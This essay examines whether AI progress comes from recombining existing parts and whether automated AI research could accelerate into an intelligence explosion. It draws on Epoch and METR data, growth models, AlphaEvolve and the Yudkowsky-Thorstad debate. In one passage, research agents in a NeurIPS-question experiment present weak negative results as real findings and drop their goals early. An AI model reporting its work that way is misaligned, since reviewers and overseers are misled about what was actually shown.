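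The bricolage account fits this history well. The transformer appeared about a year after layer normalisation, the newest part in the table, so there was little delay in combining the parts. But engineers already had another form of normalisation in 2015, and nobody knows whether it would have been good enough for a transformer. Listing the parts is also much easier now than in 2016, when nobody knew that the sequential network was unnecessary.

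### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models also combined existing methods. Researchers had shown by 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their working. Reinforcement learning, which tries different actions and makes the successful ones more likely, was decades old. Developers had a model try many lines of reasoning on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with automatic tests, then reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers.

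Some developers have released versions of the same underlying model with and without reasoning, so comparing the versions' scores from Epoch gives a rough test of what reasoning added.

| Answers directly | Reasons before answering | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking: 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 136.2 | 1.0 |

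DeepSeek released its two models 25 days apart, and the gain equals about a year of progress at the old rate. Gemini's gain was small, which suggests that adding reasoning didn't always work as well, although the scores for both Gemini versions are uncertain by several points. The comparison also reflects more than training methods, because a reasoning model uses more computing for each answer.

Engineers make an AI agent by connecting a language model to other software, called a harness. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the harness carries it out and returns the result so the model can propose the next one. All METR's recent horizons are for combinations of this kind. When METR moved to its new tasks in January, it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because they would have needed major changes to the harness. The trend since 2019 therefore compares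 systems made of different parts.

Agents have also become better at using ordinary computer programs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These results are for complete systems, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it.

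### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives a clearer measurement. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and solve puzzles in few moves. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter".

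The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the text a model can process at one time. A long task can produce more text than fits, and older systems replaced that text with a summary, which lost details. In a newer method that OpenAI describes for Codex, its programming tool, Astra keeps notes as it works and can search its earlier messages and results for anything missing from them. Notes and search are old ideas, and in Codex they help a model use what it has already found.

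The software around a model, called a harness, can greatly improve its score without any change to the model. Astra scored 37.3 percentage points below the maximum with the standard harness and almost reached the maximum with the other. A forecaster who looked only at models would have overlooked this improvement.

But the model mattered at least as much as the harness. In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, about twice as high. To separate the two contributions, researchers would also need to test an older model with equally good notes and search. If it improved as much as Astra, the harness would be useful by itself, but if it barely improved, the gain would depend on a model good enough to use the notes.

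ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score doesn't demonstrate general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. The 99.9% score also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

### Dividing the gains among the parts

Economists and AI researchers often divide progress into the effect of using more computing and the effect of using it better. Based on its capability scale, Epoch AI estimates that the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, three years of better software have the same effect as a 216-fold increase in training computing.

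Epoch calculates this figure as the progress left over after accounting for computing. It combines the effects of new designs, better data, better training methods and many small adjustments, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. It is also an industry average, so it can't show whether progress came from a few important combinations or thousands of minor changes.

Dividing the gain further is difficult even with perfect experiments, because parts can make one another more useful. Suppose one method halves the computing a model needs and another cuts it to a third, but together they cut it to a twelfth. The first method seems to provide a factor of 2 if engineers add it before the other, but a factor of 4 if they add it after. On a logarithmic scale, its share of the total gain is 28% in the first case and 56% in the second. Neither share is the single correct one, because some of the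 benefit comes from using the methods together.

This supports the bricolage account's claim that what matters is how parts fit together. It also makes the account hard to test by removing one part at a time. An experimenter might find that each part has a modest effect and conclude that the total improvement should have been small.

### Did computing power choose the winning combinations?

A rival explanation is that the growth of computing power both produced the trend and determined which combinations worked. Researchers try many designs, and those that make good use of more computing become standard. For example, removing the sequential network made the transformer much easier to train on the available chips.

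Some methods may be useful only on a large scale. Davidson raises this possibility when he writes about algorithms that emerge only at new scales. Suppose a new method can do with C units of computing what an old method does with C^1.2. With 1,000 units, the new method saves a factor of about 4. With 10 billion, it saves a factor of 100. Researchers might reasonably have ignored a known method like this in 2015, then considered it essential in 2025 because they had much more computing.

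In that case, cheap computing is itself one of the missing components, and a cost curve can help predict when it will arrive. The trend-extrapolation account is strongest here because, as with the transistor, a forecaster didn't have to name the new part in advance.

Computing alone doesn't explain the break in 2024 well. DeepSeek's two models started from the same base model, so more computing for the base model's training can't explain the difference between them. The WeirdML scores are also hard to reconcile with a general effect of computing, which should have raised them too. Better training for particular kinds of task explains both results more easily. But Epoch points out that several changes happened within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer. The public data can't separate their effects.

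The cause of the later acceleration at Anthropic is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both findings can be true, because inputs include researchers and experiments as well as training compute. Steady growth in compute could also have sustained the earlier rate of progress while something else caused the acceleration.

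### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what comes next. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is correct, and the measures on which progress sped up in 2024 mostly cover mathematics and programming, where it can. No comparable check exists for choosing a promising research question or judging an argument. On the bricolage account, such a check may be a missing component.

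METR's latest results give some support to that view. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

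A single set of results can't show whether performance on these tasks has stalled or is improving later than the ECI. The trend is still useful for predicting when performance will improve if the lag is a constant number of years. But if improvement depends on a check that nobody knows how to build, performance could stay poor while the ECI keeps rising. Epoch's trend line puts the record score at about 170 in January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176, but a model could reach that score without being able to design a useful test.

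## Can AI that does research lift the limits on recombination?

In Weitzman's model of recombination, society runs out of money for testing ideas long before it runs out of ideas. Until recently, people have chosen the combinations and tested them. If AI could do this work, the huge supply of untried combinations might lead to faster progress. Recombination would then produce the kind of accelerating growth that people expect when they extrapolate past trends.

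AI could help by predicting which combinations will work, so that researchers waste fewer tests, or by doing the research itself, so that society can run more tests.

### Predicting which combinations will work

The company Atomwise uses AI to predict which of an enormous number of possible molecules might make useful drugs. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) built a growth model around this kind of prediction.

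1. The world has a stock of knowledge, A, and each researcher can draw on A^φ pieces of it, where φ lies between 0 and 1. As knowledge grows, each researcher can use a smaller share of it.
2. These pieces can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, most of them useless.
3. Each researcher makes discoveries at a rate proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well researchers can search the combinations. As θ approaches 0, this becomes ln Z.

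The table shows how much θ matters when φ = 0.5.

| Stock of knowledge | Pieces a researcher can use | Possible combinations | Discoveries at θ = 0 | Discoveries at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | About 10^30 | 69 | 10,230 |

If knowledge increases a hundredfold and the number of researchers stays fixed, the result depends on θ. At θ = 0, each researcher becomes only ten times as productive, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge falls to a tenth of what it was. At θ = 0.1, each researcher becomes about a thousand times as productive and the growth rate rises tenfold.

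Agrawal and his co-authors compare θ = 0 to a researcher who starts from a combination that works and changes one element at a time. The number of such changes rises only in proportion to what the researcher knows. With a higher θ, the researcher can also look further from known combinations. Agrawal's team expects AI to help with this.

They assume that θ falls back to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any AI. A better AI therefore speeds up growth for a while, but growth then returns to its old rate. They chose this assumption partly to avoid runaway growth, which they think would break any reasonable growth model. If θ instead stays above zero, however slightly, growth eventually accelerates without limit. Their model can't be used to determine whether AI will cause a singularity, but it does show that a singularity would require AI's ability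 to search to keep up with the number of combinations.

A fixed improvement in the search is not enough. In the earlier example with 100 ideas, making the search ten times cheaper would pay for just one more round. Testing every pair in the sixth round would cost $153 trillion. Suppose an AI could pick out a tenth of the pairs that contained nine-tenths of the viable ones. The sixth round would then cost about $15 trillion, less than the American economy produces in a year. But it would yield about 1.4 million new ideas, and testing the best tenth of the next round's pairs would cost about $100,000 trillion.

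AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge has a more lasting effect in this model, because it raises φ. If duplicated work is negligible and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1%/(1 − φ). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 would permanently increase growth from 2% to 4%. This result depends on assuming that complexity gradually reduces θ but not φ, and it isn't obvious why a growing literature would be easier to master than a growing set of combinations.

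Better predictions may also shift the bottleneck to laboratory testing. In a later model of drug and materials research, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl show that AI can increase or reduce the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. Good predictions save researchers from testing hopeless drugs, but they can also make more drugs seem worth testing.

### When does automated research accelerate?

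The condition for acceleration is simplest if AI does all the research.

1. Technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
2. Better technology makes AI researchers cheaper or more capable, so research effort grows in step with technology, and R is proportional to A.
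3. Substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. In the following examples, λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential growth |
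| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | Ever slower growth |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. What matters is whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with two links, one from better algorithms to more capable AI and one from more capable AI to more research effort. The strength of the loop depends on the product of the two effects. If a 1% improvement in algorithms adds only 0.5% to research effort, perhaps because people still do much of the work, growth accelerates only if λ is more than twice β.

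They call growth a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it would keep speeding up without more human researchers, more training compute or any other outside input. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

### Chips and experiments

Researchers have to try most AI methods on computers to find out whether they work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, but an attempt to measure how far researchers can replace computing was inconclusive.

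Gains also shrink quickly when AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces total computing to 55% of its original level. Making it infinitely efficient would reduce the total only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve limits it.

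The same paper gives an extreme example of algorithms that need larger computers. Capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further does nothing, so even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for more chips to make further progress.

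Companies can get around this limit by spending the revenue from better AI on chips. This loop is slower than rewriting software, because companies have to build data centres. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### AlphaEvolve's search for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an AI system that searches for new programs by altering the ones it has already found (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

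1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score new ones.
2. AlphaEvolve selects one earlier program to change and several others as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores, then proposes a change.
4. A computer runs the new program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising programs for use in later rounds.

Arthur and Polak's simulation of logic circuits worked in much the same way, but it wired the components together at random. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the use of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, where the language model bases its changes on the logic of the earlier programs and on advice from a human expert.

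The quality of these suggestions seems to matter a great deal. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from a small language model, and larger models didn't improve its results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and better models improve its results. But AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single program, while FunSearch needed programs that one processor could score within 20 minutes. The total computing needed for a discovery may therefore not have fallen as much as the number of suggestions.

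Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, it found a better way to schedule work in data centres, simplified a circuit in the company's AI chips, and sped up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve uses. So AI has already helped improve AI, but small improvements like these could happen many times without leading to an explosion.

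AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the results, which excludes experiments that people have to carry out by hand. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also has trouble forming hypotheses without outside sources and turning ideas into complex code spread over several files.

Even with automatic scoring, AI can make little progress on something that people have already spent a long time improving. Programmers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, have found 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, the full gain would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work. METR then had six AI models try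 to improve a version that was already highly optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they contributed little.

That was a hard starting point. Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human standard in another experiment, which used a much larger automated search. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples. If the robots can reach only the low branches, they may pick a lot of fruit at first and then very little. A fast start is therefore weak evidence that automated research will keep accelerating.

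### Automated research on open questions

Much research can't be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such research by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors could judge the agents' work in detail.

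For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

| Criterion | Paper on AI personas | Paper on a neural network for data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
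| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like those the original authors took. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

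Both agents also gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Each had AI reviewers assess its drafts dozens of times. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. In terms of Agrawal's model, they kept searching near a combination that didn't work, though they had the money to look elsewhere.

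The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original software probably wasn't the main cause. They planned further tests with newer models. These results are for agents from mid-2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so they may already understate what the best agents can do.

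### What AI companies report

AI companies' own figures suggest that automation is spreading quickly. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from writing all the code themselves, to using chatbots for short pieces of it, to using agents that edit whole files.

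Cunningham and colleagues collected several other measures, and Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much its researchers spend on coding agents.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their speed-up from Claude | About fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview |
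| Anthropic | How often Claude beat people at research decisions | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used for coding by AI | Up 100-fold in six months |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on agents | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

The spending figures measure how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much it gets in return. Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as much progress, since AI can make code longer or encourage people to build things they don't need. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In a broader survey by METR, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but a 2025 experiment found that it slowed experienced programmers down.

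The 64% figure is the most relevant to Kirgis's results because it concerns judgement. But making one good decision is easier than managing a project for six days, especially when the right decision is to abandon several days of work.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used three quantities to estimate whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

1. **The return to research.** They assume that both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have been tripling each year. A 1% increase in effort therefore eventually brings about a 1% increase in efficiency, which means that λ equals β.
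2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.72 raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** For the loop to sustain itself, research effort also has to grow 2.72-fold over those 6.5 points. That is about 15% per point.

There is almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model didn't clearly show any benefit to engineers. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a speed-up of almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and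 conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

Feedback below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9% per point instead of 15%, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on. These improvements add up to 2.5%, so progress could become about two and a half times as fast while still depending on people and chips. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 is therefore compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself.

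The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Epoch AI's figures imply that it grows about sixfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9.4%, almost the same as the estimate. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably sped up too, which would raise the threshold.

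The effect may also have risen recently above its 9% average. If the whole fourfold speed-up came during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent effect would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing.

Two of the researchers call their estimate "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their assessment seems right. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which measurements would settle the question, and AI companies could publish several of them.

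### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on the returns to intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Walsh's machine, whose gains halve each time, has a k of 0.5.

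The speed of each round also matters. In the first man-made reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a few of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second. For AI, building a chip factory is a slow round of improvement, while rewriting software could be a fast one.

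Yudkowsky's main evidence for strong returns comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improving intelligence did not get drastically harder. People then invented farming, science and computers, though they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind, so he expects it to progress much faster than human civilisation has.

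He acknowledges that this account of evolution is greatly oversimplified. Evolution also improved brains by a very different method from engineering, and its record ends at human intelligence, where the forecast begins. The point about reinvestment is stronger because it gives a reason why human history might be a poor guide to AI, though it does not establish how large the returns would be.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified the growth they predict. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing the growth is possible isn't enough.

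He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His other main example is the eighteenfold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law.

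Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though, because growth can accelerate at any β below λ. Moore's law even supports the case for an explosion. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year on a logarithmic scale while research effort grew by about 7%, so a 1% increase in effort brought roughly a 5% increase in transistors. If better chips had increased research effort in the same proportion, chip design would have accelerated enormously. It didn't because chips couldn't replace the human researchers.

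Evidence from the economy as a whole supports Thorstad much better. Among the periods Agrawal and colleagues list, American productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970, at 1.89% a year. Research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep economic growth steady, so a 1% increase in effort raises productivity by at most about a third of a percent. An explosion in software could therefore happen without a similar one in medicine, farming or construction.

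*The Singularity is not coming* (2012) is more pessimistic, calculating from a simple simulation that a self-improving AI would stagnate. The simulation gives a field 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty, and each researcher in turn takes the best set available for a fixed amount of effort. The first researcher contributes 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. The essay treats this as an exponential decline, but in an exponential decline each contribution would be the same fraction of the one before, and here that fraction rises from 39% to 79%. The result also depends on a fixed pool of discoveries, whereas on the bricolage account each discovery adds to the pool.

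Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable for claims that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but it is a much weaker objection to claims of a temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate of the probability was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with excellent records.

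### New combinations or new components?

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49.

This result is a new combination that can also serve as a component. For example, a programmer can divide a 16 × 16 matrix into sixteen 4 × 4 blocks and apply the method at both levels. This takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications, compared with 2,401 for Strassen's method and 4,096 for the ordinary one. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that then found the method, so it made a tool and used it to make something else, as happened in the history of radio.

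Most of AlphaEvolve's other mathematical results are harder to build on. One improves the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar method to filling a grid with as many 1s as possible without creating a forbidden pattern. For example, a 3 × 3 grid can hold at most six 1s without four of them forming the corners of a rectangle. These results are new objects that satisfy definitions written by people. They may interest other mathematicians, but they don't automatically provide a method or concept to use elsewhere.

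A new concept would be much harder to find with this kind of search, because its value may become clear only after people have used it for years. The same is true of many human inventions, and most human research also combines earlier work. Reviewers in Kirgis's experiment found new datasets and some new methods in the agents' papers, though the papers relied mainly on earlier research.

None of these examples depends on a newly discovered physical phenomenon, Arthur's other source of components, and AlphaEvolve can't run the experiments that would reveal one. But AI might still help people recognise phenomena in results they already have. A system that suggested the right explanation to Fermi's group in 1934 could have brought the discovery of fission forward by four years without a new experiment.
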